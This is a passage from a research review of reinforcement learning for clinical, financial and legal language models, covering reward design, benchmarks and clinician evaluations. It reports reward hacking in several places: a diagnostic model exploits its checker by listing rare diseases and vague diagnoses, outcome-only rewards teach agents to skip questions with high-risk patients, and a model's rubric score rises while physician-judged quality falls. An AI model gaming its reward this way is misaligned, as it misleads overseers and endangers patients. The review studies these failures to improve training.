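Reinforcement learning alone failed at this task. The untrained Qwen2.5 models quickly learned the required layout but not how to produce correct codes. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of relevant knowledge, since clinical notes and billing data are private and rarely appear in pretraining text.

The researchers therefore started with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model the notes and the correct codes, had it write justifications, and used these as training examples. An expert who inspected the justifications found that they followed a sensible order but often contained factual errors, such as misjudging how serious a complication was.

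The researchers then divided a set of about 47,000 cases between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in different proportions. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by about ten points over the supervised model at every split. Some of this gain could come from extra data, because the reinforcement stage used cases that the supervised stage had not. But the gain was similar at every split, which suggests that the number of extra cases was not the main cause.

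After reinforcement learning, the model was less likely to find the correct code at least once in eight attempts. The exam results showed a similar pattern, but a model could often guess the right letter on those. Guessing is much less likely to work with over 700 codes, so this result is better evidence that the training made the model more reliable at using what it had already learned, but also made its answers somewhat less varied.

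More supervised examples also led to higher accuracy after reinforcement learning, with each doubling adding about the same number of points. The best model used 90 per cent of the data for supervised fine-tuning and 10 per cent for reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues conclude that for tasks like this one, more supervised training may be a better use of computing power than more reinforcement learning.

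### Practising diagnosis with incomplete information

The coding model still has an advantage over a doctor seeing a new patient because it reads a summary written at the end of the stay, when the hospital knew much more about what was wrong. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* starts earlier, when a pathologist has a patient's history and a description of tissue under the microscope but still needs further tests.

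The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 959 published cases. At the first stage, the model lists possible diagnoses in order of likelihood and proposes tests. At the second, it receives test results and gives a more precise diagnosis. A larger model checks whether the true diagnosis is on the list, and the reward depends on its position i:

reward = exp(−i / τ) / sum of exp(−j / τ) over every position j on the list

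The number τ sets the penalty for listing extra diagnoses. Suppose the correct diagnosis comes first on a list of three. The reward is 0.73 when τ is 0.8, the value used before test results arrive, and 0.56 when τ is 1.5, the value used afterwards. Naming only the correct diagnosis earns 1 in both cases, so the model has a stronger incentive to commit to one diagnosis once it has the results. It can also earn a bonus of 0.1 for proposing tests that would distinguish between the diagnoses on its list.

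The model learned to exploit the checker by adding rare diseases to every list in case one matched, and by using descriptions vague enough to cover several diseases. The researchers added a penalty for diagnoses that contradicted the facts, such as a disease that someone of the patient's sex can't have. For some cases, they also gave the checker similar but incorrect diagnoses. An answer that matched most of these as well was too vague to earn the reward.

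The model trained with the position-based reward reached a final accuracy of 38.2 per cent, compared with 31.4 per cent for the version given a reward of 1 for any list containing the right diagnosis. Its first lists were also shorter, averaging 7.4 diagnoses instead of 9.6. This is good evidence for the reward design, because the two versions differed only in how they were rewarded.

It is hard to tell how much reinforcement learning itself added, because the published results don't include a score for the untrained 7-billion-parameter model. They compare the trained model with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which scored 31.4 per cent on the final diagnosis. A 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 did better than both, at 48.9 per cent.

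Some of the test results were artificial too. When a case report lacked a result the model had requested, another language model generated one, using the true diagnosis and a database of how often particular diseases produce particular results. About 85 per cent of the simulated results were correct. The simulator also worked offline, so the model trained on the two stages without carrying out a full investigation.

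### When the reward covers only the final decision

Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, looked more closely at how a model decides what to ask and when to stop. They built three simulated tasks: reviewing a request for more medication, assessing chest or abdominal pain, and choosing a dose of a blood thinner. Each case has hidden facts, and the model can ask about one at a time before choosing an action. They score each case as follows:

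score = value of the chosen action − 0.03 × number of questions

The value depends on how well the action suits the patient's hidden condition. In one simulated case of abdominal pain, the best strategy is to ask about four findings and then start emergency treatment, which scores 0.83. A model trained only on this score usually asked one question and admitted the patient to hospital without emergency treatment, which scored 0.17.

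A reward like this can favour a dangerous shortcut when emergencies are rare. Suppose a model skips one question in each of 30 cases. In 29 of them, the decision stays the same and the score rises by 0.03, for a total gain of 0.87. In the other, the model misses an emergency and the score falls from 0.83 to 0.17, a loss of 0.66. The average score goes up even though the model has become less safe.

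Murphy and Saenz tried to prevent this by also rewarding useful questions:

training reward = score + λ × total reduction in uncertainty

Entropy measures the uncertainty about the patient's condition. It is zero when the known facts settle the condition and larger when several conditions remain likely. Suppose two conditions are equally likely, and one answer changes the odds to 90 to 10. Entropy falls by about 0.37. Multiplying that by λ, set here to 0.2, gives a reward of 0.07, which exceeds the 0.03 penalty for asking the question. Repeating a question brings no reward because the answer adds no information.

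They trained MedGemma, a 4-billion-parameter medical model, with GRPO. The table shows the results for two of the tasks. All the scores exclude the extra credit for questions, so the model couldn't raise its scores just by collecting that credit.

| Task and training | Questions per case | Score on all cases | Score on high-risk cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest or abdominal pain, before training | 2.5 | 0.251 | 0.160 |
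| Rewarded for the outcome only | 1.8 | 0.285 | 0.098 |
| Also rewarded for useful questions | 2.1 | 0.313 | 0.157 |
| Medication requests, after SFT | 2.8 | 0.318 | 0.195 |
| Rewarded for the outcome only | 1.3 | 0.431 | 0.032 |
| Also rewarded for useful questions | 1.6 | 0.415 | 0.043 |

In both tasks, training on the outcome alone raised the overall score but lowered the score on high-risk cases. Adding a reward for useful questions helped with chest and abdominal pain, but the model still asked far fewer questions than the optimal strategy's average of 3.8. With medication requests, the added reward did little to preserve the careful questioning the model had learned through supervised fine-tuning.

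The high-risk scores for chest and abdominal pain are very uncertain because only two of the 60 test cases were high-risk. The result for moderate-risk patients is more reliable, since there were 35 of them and the researchers trained three models with each reward. When they sampled 12 attempts per case, at least one came close to the optimal score in 38 per cent of moderate-risk cases with the outcome reward and 67 per cent with credit for questions.

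The right amount of credit also depends on the task. When choosing a dose of blood thinner, the best strategy was to ask three questions on average. The model averaged 1.2 questions with λ at 0.03, 2.7 with λ at 0.1 and 4.1 with λ at 0.2. A developer who copied the setting from the chest pain task would have trained the model to ask too many questions.

With a third method, which trained questioning and decision-making separately, the model asked even more questions in the chest and abdominal pain task, reaching five per case by the end of training. It did better on high-risk patients for a while, but it lost that advantage and began investigating low-risk patients unnecessarily.

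### Safety measures for clinical agents

An average score can hide all of these problems, so Murphy and Saenz reviewed what the model did in each case and reported high-risk patients separately. They looked for seven kinds of failure:

- Deciding without asking for any relevant information.
- Repeatedly deciding after a single question when the case needs more.
- Acting before obtaining the findings that would justify the action.
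- Choosing emergency treatment without evidence for it.
- Overusing a middle option that works well enough for common cases.
- Asking far more questions than necessary, especially for low-risk patients.
- Getting worse on high-risk cases while the average score improves.

These checks affected the interpretation of the blood thinner results. After training with the outcome reward alone, the model scored higher than before on patients at high risk of clots, but it did so by treating aggressively after very few questions, without properly weighing the risk of bleeding.

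Counting only the best of several attempts can be misleading, as the medication task shows. After training on the outcome reward, in every high-risk case at least one of 12 attempts still scored close to the optimum. But the average attempt had become much worse, and a patient would normally get only one attempt.

Murphy and Saenz also tested whether reinforcement learning could repair a gap in the supervised training. They removed 70 per cent of the high-risk examples before SFT. The model then scored well overall but very badly (−0.285) on high-risk patients. Reinforcement learning with credit for questions raised this score to 0.092, and the model made fewer terrible decisions. However, the share of high-risk cases in which at least one of 12 attempts came close to optimal fell from 100 to 14 per cent.

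These experiments show that an outcome reward can teach bad habits, but we can't infer from them how often this would happen in practice. The patients are simulated, every answer is a clear yes or no, and clinicians haven't checked the values assigned to different actions. Each result comes from a single training run, except for the main comparison on chest and abdominal pain.

### Noticing what a client has left out

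A simulated patient can supply missing information on request, but the model must first detect that something is missing. *RealFin* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this in finance by removing essential information from exam-style questions in English and Chinese. The missing information might be an assumption about interest rates, the method for valuing an asset, a restriction in a contract or the applicable accounting standard.

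In one of the original questions, the yield on a five-year government bond should fall by 25 basis points, or a quarter of a percentage point. The altered version asks how far the yield will fall but gives too little information to work it out. GPT-5.1-mini still chose 25 from the four options and rated its confidence at 85 out of 100.

In a further test, the researchers replaced the expected answer with "none of the above". They recorded how often a model chose this option and how often its explanation identified what was missing. The table shows the results, as percentages, for Fin-R1 and DianJin-R1, the two financial models trained with GRPO, and for XuanYuan3, another financial model, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

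| Model | Chose "none of the above", English | Identified what was missing, English | Chose "none of the above", Chinese | Identified what was missing, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fin-R1, 7B | 84.5 | 42.5 | 77.7 | 41.1 |
| DianJin-R1, 32B | 88.3 | 29.2 | 77.7 | 5.7 |
| XuanYuan3, 70B | 84.7 | 8.4 | 61.7 | 5.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.1 | 20.7 | 84.6 | 1.1 |

The explanations are more informative than the choices, because "None of the above" was the right answer to every question in this test and a model that always picked it would have scored 100 per cent. A financial adviser also needs to know what information is missing to ask the client for it. Even Fin-R1 identified the missing information less than half the time.

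Fin-R1 did better than the other models at explaining its choice, but Dai, Lin and colleagues didn't test the model it was built from, so we can't tell whether reinforcement learning was responsible. DianJin-R1 had similar training and did much worse on the Chinese questions, which suggests that GRPO isn't enough by itself.

Rewarding only correct answers could make this problem worse. On a question with four options, a blind guess scores 0.25 on average and declining to answer scores 0, so training on such questions favours guessing. Filtering out incomplete questions before training, as Hayrapetyan and colleagues did, doesn't correct this. Dai, Lin and colleagues suggest rewarding models for identifying missing information and penalising unsupported assumptions, but they haven't trained a model this way.

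### Tests based on real clinical and legal tasks

Some newer tests are much closer to everyday work. *HealthBench Professional* uses tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT, including questions about patient care, writing and documentation, and medical research. Physicians wrote the conversations, and at least three physicians developed the scoring criteria for each. OpenAI claims that GPT-5.4 beat doctors on this test, even when the doctors had unlimited time and web access (The Decoder, *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*).

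If the claim holds up, it matters for anyone deciding whether to use GPT-5.4. But it is weak evidence about RLVR, because it compares a finished product with doctors rather than with an earlier version of the same model. The product's performance could come from better pretraining, supervised examples, human feedback or other kinds of reinforcement learning. OpenAI developed both the model and the test, so an independent replication would be more convincing.

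In law, *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) does compare a finished model with its starting point. Thomson Reuters developed the model for legal, tax and journalistic work by further training the openly available Qwen3.5-397B. The score rose from 70.6 to 85.7 per cent on the Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark, which tests multi-step legal tasks. The other gains in law and tax were smaller, with scores rising from 87.3 to 88.9 on long legal research tasks and from 78.7 to 82.4 on the equivalent tax tasks.

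These results show that further training can make an already capable model better at realistic legal tasks. However, besides using reinforcement learning, the developers trained the model on carefully selected text, adjusted its values and taught it to use new tools. The reinforcement learning covered long research tasks and rewarded the model for using sources faithfully and citing them accurately, a broader standard than matching a stored answer.

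Chen, Parker and colleagues also retrained Qwen3.5-397B to change its values. The resulting model, Snowdon, scored only 56.3 per cent on the Harvey test, so training aimed at something other than legal skill can be associated with a 14-point drop. This makes it difficult to tell how much each part of training contributes to a score. To measure the effect of reinforcement learning on legal work, they would need to compare scores immediately before and after that stage.

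### The same model with and without RLVR

None of these studies makes the most useful comparison, which would be to have professionals use the same model in their work with and without RLVR training.

Wang and colleagues come closest to testing this, because they tested the same model on real hospital notes before and after reinforcement learning. But they compared its codes with those in the records and didn't give it to coders to use. The JPO experiments on Chinese criminal cases made a similar comparison with real court records. But predicting a sentence from facts a court has already established is only a small part of a lawyer's work, and the model didn't have to gather evidence or advise anyone.

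*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter model's performance on clinical consultations before and after training, though it used a rubric instead of an answer key. The model's rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A model can evidently improve on the measure used in training while becoming less helpful to the person asking.

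Assigning billing codes would be a practical task for a workplace trial. A hospital could randomly give its coders drafts from either the supervised model or the reinforcement learning model, then measure how long they took and how many errors remained in the final codes. Higher accuracy might not save much time. If one model gets 45 codes right out of 100 and the other gets 55, a coder who doesn't know which drafts are wrong still has to check all 100, so the ten extra correct codes may save only a few minutes of typing. Coders could save much more time if the model's explanations point to the right passages in the notes. But if the explanations make wrong codes look convincing, coders could finish faster and leave more mistakes in the bills.

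## What do clinicians find when they read the reasoning of these models?

In two blinded studies from 2026, clinicians usually preferred the reasoning of a model trained with reinforcement learning to the alternative. The biggest improvement was in clarity in one study and completeness in the other. There was weaker evidence that the medical content was better. Neither study had clinicians compare the same model before and after training on answer matching alone, so the ratings don't show how that reward affects a model's reasoning.

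### Right answers and wrong reasons

*MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) includes a case that shows why the final answer isn't enough. A 42-year-old woman has blurred vision and mild pain in her left eye. Fluid has collected under the retina, and the front chamber of the eye is unusually shallow. There are a few inflammatory cells in the vitreous, the gel behind the lens, but no inflammation in the front chamber. The correct diagnosis is central serous chorioretinopathy, in which fluid leaks under the retina.

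The researchers' own model, also called MedGuideX, gave this diagnosis, but its reasoning placed the inflammatory cells in the front chamber, where the doctors had found none. OpenAI's GPT-5 reported the cells correctly but chose posterior scleritis, an inflammation at the back of the eye. A reward for matching the answer key would give MedGuideX 1 and GPT-5 0, although GPT-5 read this finding more accurately. The error did no harm here, but in another patient, doctors might need the cells' location to tell two diseases apart.

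### Three clinicians and 521 psychiatric questions

The larger of the two studies concerns psychiatry. Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning*, trained Qwen3 models of four sizes with a method called ClinMPO. Five psychiatry experts wrote a rubric for it with three scales:

- Clinical accuracy and completeness, from 0 to 10. A response earns 2 points for correctly handling each of five things: the cause of the illness, the symptoms, the examination findings, the alternative diagnoses and the treatment.
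- Clarity and concision, either −1 or +1. Repetition, vagueness and unfinished statements lose the point.
- Organisation and logical coherence, either −1 or +1. A response loses the point if it contradicts itself or reaches a conclusion that its evidence doesn't support.

The experts couldn't score every attempt during training, so Lin and colleagues built a reward model, ClinRM, to apply the rubric. They trained it on 18,569 examples that GPT-5 had drafted from psychiatry articles. Five clinical experts checked a tenth of the examples and accepted 83 per cent of those.

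In ClinMPO, the ClinRM score replaces the check against the answer key, so answer matching can't explain what the clinicians saw. The key still has an indirect influence, because ClinRM receives the correct answer when it scores a response.

Lin and colleagues also trained a version with GRPO and an ordinary answer-matching reward. On 1,737 test questions, the original 8-billion-parameter model scored 28.3 per cent, the supervised version 30.7, the answer-matching version 31.0 and ClinMPO 32.4. The last two are only 23 questions apart, and the researchers report significance tests only against the original model. The scores are low because the test leaves out every question that at least nine of 13 language models answered correctly. Medical students averaged 30.9 per cent.

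Three clinicians then read pairs of responses to 521 of these questions, one from the original Qwen3-8B and one from the ClinMPO version. They saw each pair in random order, without the models' names but with the correct answer. The table shows how often the ClinMPO version's response scored better, the same or worse.

| Scale | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy and completeness | 48.9% | 28.8% | 22.3% |
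| Clarity and concision | 63.9% | 33.6% | 2.5% |
| Organisation and coherence | 44.7% | 53.2% | 2.1% |

Training almost never made the writing worse, but it made the clinical content worse in more than a fifth of cases.

One of the test questions involves a therapist who feels hostile towards a client because she reminds him of the wife he is divorcing. The best option is to consult another psychologist about whether to continue. The original model went back and forth between two other options and stated that supervision wasn't on the list, although the first option offered it. The trained model identified the therapist's reaction as countertransference (feelings that a client stirs up in a therapist) and chose the consultation. The clinicians' notes criticise both the style of the original response, which was hesitant and repetitive, and its substance, because it misread the options.

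The example also suggests that the blinding was imperfect, because a clinician who reads hundreds of pairs in which one response is rambling and the other is tidy may learn to tell the two models apart.

The clinicians agreed well with one another. Fleiss' kappa, a counterpart of Cohen's kappa for several raters, ranged from 0.63 for identifying symptoms to 0.89 for alternative diagnoses. On a similar measure, agreement was 0.87 for clarity and 0.91 for organisation.

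### Higher scores for answers that stayed wrong

Lin and colleagues also sorted the pairs by whether each model had answered correctly. The table shows the average change in score from the original model to the trained one.

| Original answer | Trained answer | Clinical accuracy | Clarity | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +2.18 | +0.85 | +0.99 |
| Wrong | Wrong | +0.42 | +0.91 | +0.24 |
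| Right | Wrong | −1.88 | +0.38 | +0.25 |

The clinical score rose by about one criterion out of five when training corrected an answer, and fell by nearly as much when training made a correct answer wrong. Some link between the answer and the score is to be expected, because a wrong diagnosis usually involves a mistake about the evidence. But the clinicians could also see the correct answer, and it is easier to find fault with an argument when you know its conclusion is wrong.

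The pairs in which both answers were wrong avoid most of this problem, because neither response has the advantage of matching the answer key. In these pairs, clarity rose by almost half of its range, while clinical accuracy rose by only 0.42 points out of 10. The trained model may have handled the symptoms or findings slightly better and still picked the wrong option, or the clinicians may have rated its responses as more accurate because they were written more clearly.

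The last row is some evidence against the second explanation. Clarity went up there while the clinical score went down, so the clinicians could apparently judge the medicine separately from the writing. But in those pairs they could see from the key which response to mark down. Without the key, a slight bias towards clear writing could account for the whole 0.42. Researchers could test this by having an editor make the original model's responses clearer without changing their medical content. If the clinical scores still rose, clarity would be affecting them.

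The pairs in which both answers were wrong are probably the largest group. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation between which questions a model answered correctly before ClinMPO and which it answered correctly afterwards. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this implies that training corrected roughly 400 of the 1,737 answers and turned roughly 330 from right to wrong, while about half were wrong both times. Some of the answers marked wrong both times may be right, because the test excluded questions that at least nine of the 13 models answered correctly, and such filtering tends to raise the share of questions with errors in the answer key.

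The clearer reasoning has a drawback when the answer gets worse. Readers could take the original model's wavering reasoning as a sign not to rely on it, but a short, well-organised argument for the wrong treatment gives them no such sign.

ClinRM also judges clarity more reliably than clinical accuracy. Lin and colleagues compared its preferences with those of clinicians, leaving out pairs that either had rated as a tie. The two agreed on clarity in all 152 remaining pairs and on organisation in 70 of 72. On clinical accuracy they agreed in only 147 of 205, or 72 per cent, where chance would give 50. The rubric gives clinical accuracy the most points, but a model learns most reliably from the most consistent part of a reward.

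The clinicians used the same rubric that ClinRM had applied during training. This is a fair way to check that the training worked, but doctors who chose their own criteria might have noticed other faults. The clinicians also read no outputs from the supervised or answer-matching versions, so we can't tell how much of the improvement either version would have produced.

### Comparing two correct diagnoses

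Shen and colleagues removed the influence of the final answer by choosing cases that both models had diagnosed correctly. Their model is also more relevant to this report because its reinforcement learning stage used an ordinary answer-matching reward.

Shen and colleagues based the training questions on clinical guidelines, which they turned into small computer programs. Suppose a guideline recommends drug A, or drug B for patients allergic to A, and half the usual dose of either if the kidneys work poorly. The program takes the patient's allergy status and kidney function and returns a drug and a dose. The researchers could then make up a patient, run the program to get the answer, and have a language model write a reasoning trace that followed the program's steps.

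They also generated what-if questions. For example, they might tell the model that a patient without the allergy should receive half a dose of drug A, leave out her kidney function, and ask what she should receive if she were allergic. The model must infer from the half dose that her kidneys work poorly, so the answer is half a dose of drug B.

This process started with 841 American guideline documents and produced 2,793 working programs. Language models extracted the recommendations and checked the decision rules, so a rule could have survived if they misread it the same way in both steps.

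The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to teach a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to reproduce the traces, including those for what-if questions. They then applied GRPO to the simpler questions, with the same rewards for answers and layout as Med-RLVR. The model's average over four medical tests rose from 53.3 to 58.8 per cent, compared with 65.3 for GPT-5. In another version of the GRPO stage, a judge model also rewarded reasoning that was consistent with the guidelines. That version averaged 56.2 per cent, so rewarding the reasoning directly didn't improve the answers here.

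Two practising physicians compared MedGuideX with GPT-5 on 30 cases from published reports. Each read 20 cases, ten of them in common, which gave 40 judgements on each question. For each case, they saw the correct diagnosis and the two models' responses, unlabelled and in random order. Both responses were supposed to have the correct diagnosis, so a physician couldn't prefer one explanation just because its diagnosis was right.

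| Which response was better? | MedGuideX | GPT-5 | Same |
|---|---|---|---|
| True to the evidence in the case | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Medically valid reasoning | 23 | 6 | 11 |
| Complete reasoning | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Clear and focused | 17 | 16 | 7 |

MedGuideX did better on every question about substance and about equally well on clarity, the reverse of the pattern in psychiatry. Shen and colleagues report win rates that exclude ties, such as 85 per cent for being true to the evidence. That figure is accurate but is based on 20 of the 40 judgements, because the physicians saw no difference in the other 20.

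The lopsided result for completeness may be partly due to length. In the eye case, MedGuideX's reasoning is eight sentences long and GPT-5's is three. A longer explanation has room for more findings and more alternative diagnoses. OpenAI also doesn't show users GPT-5's full reasoning, so the physicians compared MedGuideX's trace with an explanation GPT-5 wrote for readers.

The same concern applies to a second measure, the share of reasoning steps in the published case reports that also appear in a model's response. According to a judge model, MedGuideX covered 62.8 per cent of the steps and GPT-5 covered 50.8 per cent. Yet GPT-5 diagnosed 55.0 per cent of the cases in this collection correctly and MedGuideX only 41.4 per cent, so a model that covers more of a clinician's steps doesn't necessarily diagnose more cases correctly.

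The two diagnoses may also not both have been correct in every case. The paper's sample questionnaire page describes a man with severe abdominal pain whose correct diagnosis is hyperlipaemic abdominal crisis, pain caused by very high levels of fat in the blood. One response gives this diagnosis, but the other gives acute pancreatitis, a different condition that the scan didn't support. If this was one of the 30 cases, the cases were selected less strictly than the design requires.

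Because the study included only correct diagnoses, it can't show how MedGuideX reasons in the cases it gets wrong, which make up more than half of this collection and are the ones in which a doctor most needs to spot a mistake. The physicians also didn't read responses from the original Qwen3.5 model, so the study can't show how training changed the reasoning. If the reasoning did improve, the supervised stage is a likely cause, since that is where the model was trained to write out the steps.

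### Where physicians disagree

Physicians' judgements of reasoning are uncertain. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three physicians grade DeepSeek-V4-Pro's responses to 159 cases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a later model from the company behind R1. Each case consisted of a laboratory report with little other information, and the model had to work out what was wrong and what to do. The physicians did not grade separate reasoning traces.

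Zhao and colleagues broke the grading into 1,296 narrow decisions, such as whether the response had calculated a particular risk score correctly. The physicians had detailed criteria and agreed very well on calculations. They agreed least on whether the response had applied medical evidence properly to the patient, which is the part of the task that depends most on clinical judgement. Cohen's kappa for individual physicians on that question ranged from 0.48 to 0.69.

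On this benchmark, automated grading gave ten models an average score of 0.77 for picking out the relevant information in a report, 0.39 for calculations, 0.37 for applying evidence and 0.16 for recommending what to do. The same models answered at least 97 per cent of multiple-choice questions about guidelines correctly, but they often failed to use the guidelines when nobody pointed out the problem. They also scored only 0.17 for matching the case to the right evidence, though this may understate their ability because a response had to name its source to get credit.

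DeepSeek-V4-Pro also scored higher when Zhao and colleagues asked it for detailed answers instead of concise ones, which increased its median response from about 500 to 1,900 characters. This makes it more plausible that length helped MedGuideX in the comparison with GPT-5.

Few clinicians rated the reasoning in these studies. Three rated ClinMPO, two rated MedGuideX and four rated the billing-code model DRG-Sapphire. With two raters, one person's preference for thorough explanations can shift half of the judgements. Shen and colleagues had both physicians read ten of the cases to measure agreement, but they don't report the level of agreement alongside the results.

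### Using models to check the reasoning

Because physicians' time is expensive, many developers use judge models instead. In *Clinical-R1*, Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-5 to count features of a 3-billion-parameter model's reasoning, such as accurate medical claims, references to the patient's findings and unsupported statements. No clinicians took part, but unlike the clinicians' studies, the experiment compares the same model before and after GRPO training with a reward based on the answer and the layout.

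| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Unsupported claims before | Unsupported claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 42.0% | 50.4% | 0.69 | 1.21 |
| MedMCQA | 46.8% | 49.9% | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| MedXpertQA | 10.5% | 12.6% | 0.69 | 1.13 |

The average number of unsupported claims per response rose by more than 60 per cent on every test, even though the model answered more questions correctly. If the judges counted accurately, this is direct evidence that rewarding correct answers can make the reasoning less reliable.

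Gu and colleagues tried to prevent this with a broader reward:

reward = 10 × correct answer + reasoning structure + 0.5 × consistency

The structure term gives 1 point if the response separates a quick first impression from a careful analysis, and another 0.5 if its conclusion refers back to that analysis. The consistency term discourages irrelevant text, such as words in other languages. Simple rules can check that a response has these sections, but not whether the medical claims in them are true.

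The final model, Clinical-R1, was first fine-tuned on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and then trained with this reward. On MedQA, it made 0.76 unsupported claims per response, fewer than after GRPO alone but slightly more than before any training. The same was true on the other two tests. Its count of accurate medical claims on MedQA rose from 6.4 to 13.0, but such counts tend to rise as responses get longer.

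One question shows the kind of mistake the researchers wanted to prevent. It describes a 77-year-old woman who had radiation treatment for breast cancer years ago and now appears to have lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, and asks which risk factor is responsible. A version fine-tuned on R1's traces and then trained with GRPO described radiation as "a big risk factor" but answered that the cause was the earlier breast cancer, confusing the disease with its treatment. Clinical-R1 distinguished the two and chose radiation. The example is persuasive, but the overall results depend on judges that can make medical mistakes, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation is needed.

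Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model called Med-TIV to find errors in other models' reasoning. Med-TIV reads a question and a reasoning trace, searches a collection of medical texts as often as it needs to, and then writes a critique and a verdict on whether the trace contains an error. During training, it earns a reward when its verdict matches the trace's label and its output follows the required format. Each label marks the whole trace as correct or incorrect, so nobody has to mark individual steps.

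The researchers then used Med-TIV to choose among up to 32 attempts by a 7-billion-parameter model. This raised the model's accuracy by 23.5 per cent on MedQA and 32.0 per cent on MedXpertQA, relative to its accuracy without Med-TIV. Med-TIV needed an eighth as many attempts as earlier reward models to reach the same accuracy.

These results show that Med-TIV is good at picking out correct answers, which is easier than finding faulty steps. It could look up the right answer and reject every trace that ended differently, without locating the error in any of them. To test whether it finds faulty steps, physicians could mark the errors in a set of traces and compare them with Med-TIV's critiques. Traces that reach the right answer through a false claim would be the most useful, because checking the answer wouldn't reveal the error.

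### Did the written reasoning produce the answer?

A model's reasoning trace may not show how it reached its answer, even if every physician approves of the trace, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge in discussing ClinMPO's limitations. The trace is part of the model's output, and reading it doesn't directly measure the computation behind the answer.

The word "faithful" can hide this problem because researchers use it in different ways. The physicians who read MedGuideX's responses judged whether the reasoning was faithful to the facts of the case, while Clinical-R1's judges counted claims that were faithful to medical knowledge. A trace can do well on both measures and still be an explanation for an answer the model would have given anyway. Med-RLVR and DRG-Sapphire both drifted towards stating the answer first and explaining it afterwards, which suggests that this could happen.

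Rewarding the written reasoning for its quality, as ClinMPO does, could make the problem worse, because clearer or better organised reasoning earns a higher score even if the changes don't affect the answer.

Lin and colleagues recommend testing this by changing something and seeing what happens. Researchers could edit a finished trace, such as by replacing "no fever" with "high fever", and have the model continue from there. If the answer never changes, that step probably had little influence, although the remaining steps may have been enough to support the answer. They could also change a fact in the case. If making the patient 20 years older changes the diagnosis but the trace never mentions age, the trace has left out something that affected the answer. The information gain in Legal∆ is a rough version of the first test, since it compares the model's confidence in its answer with and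 without the reasoning.

An explanation can be useful even if it played no part in producing the answer, because a doctor can check each claim against the patient's notes and a guideline. But this takes time, and a doctor who skips the check because the reasoning reads well could be misled. ClinMPO made the reasoning read better even when its answers got worse.

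## What happens when the answer key is wrong?

A model trained against a wrong answer key learns some of the key's mistakes. The best evidence from medicine comes from MedCalc-Bench, a widely used set of medical calculations. Roughly a quarter of its test answers are probably wrong or impossible to work out from the patient's notes. A small model became more accurate when trained on corrected answers than on the originals, although the size of the benefit is uncertain. Developers can compensate mathematically for random mistakes in checking, but not for a wrong scoring rule that affects every patient in the same way.

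### How errors got into MedCalc-Bench

The first release of MedCalc-Bench has 10,053 training cases and 1,047 test cases. Several teams have used it for reinforcement learning, as in *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning*. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) checked whether MedCalc-Bench's stored answers, or labels, were right.

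The notes in MedCalc-Bench come from published case reports. GPT-3.5 matched each note to a suitable calculator, GPT-4 picked out the values the calculator needed, and a Python script computed the answer. Ye and colleagues found errors from all three steps.

One test case describes a 58-year-old man with diabetes whose blood has become dangerously acidic. The question asks for his anion gap, a measure that rises when certain acids build up in the blood, corrected for the protein albumin:

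corrected gap = sodium − chloride − bicarbonate + 2.5 × (4 − albumin)

The notes give his haemoglobin, 17.1 g/dL, but not his albumin, and GPT-4 recorded the haemoglobin value as albumin. The script then calculated 136 − 101 − 5 + 2.5 × (4 − 17.1) = −2.75. An albumin level of 17.1 is physically impossible, and the uncorrected gap is 30, which is very high and fits the man's condition. If this case were in the training set, a model would be rewarded for repeating GPT-4's mix-up but not for pointing out that the albumin value was missing.

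Some of the scripts were wrong too. The Glasgow Coma Scale measures how conscious someone is by adding up points for eye opening, speech and movement, and its script counted one value twice. If a patient scored 2, 3 and 5, for example, the total should be 10, but counting speech twice would give 13. GPT-4's albumin mistake affected one patient, but a mistake in a script can affect every patient it scores. MedCalc-Env makes up its own patients, which avoids misread notes, but a wrong formula could still give it wrong answers.

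Other questions don't fit the patient. One asks for a sodium level corrected for high blood sugar, but the woman in the notes had very low blood sugar. Ye and colleagues suggest keeping such questions and changing the stored answer to "unknown", so that a model can earn a reward for declining to answer.

### Checking 1,047 answers with little physician time

Three physicians could not recalculate the whole test set, so Ye and colleagues used a language model to choose which answers they should review first. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, each stored answer along with the values and the rule behind it, and let it search the web for the proper scoring rule. Five copies of the model reviewed each answer separately, and the researchers counted an answer as a likely error if at least four copies marked it wrong. This flagged 279 answers, or 26.6 per cent, across 40 of the 55 calculators.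 One physician checked seven of the flagged answers and agreed with Gemini on all of them.

Next, Gemini recalculated every answer from the notes and the question alone. It could search the web, run code and answer "unknown". Ye and colleagues generally kept a result only if at least four of five copies of Gemini agreed, which left 887 cases. In 220 of these, the new answer differed from the original by more than 5 per cent, and in another 66 Gemini labelled the question unanswerable. These 286 cases make up 27.3 per cent of the test set.

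Finally, the three physicians, who also co-wrote the paper, worked out the answers to 50 cases in which the original and recomputed labels disagreed strongly. They answered most of these without seeing either label. Their answers agreed with 10 of the original labels (20 per cent) and 37 of the recomputed ones (74 per cent). For whole-number scores below 20, Ye and colleagues counted a difference of one point as agreement.

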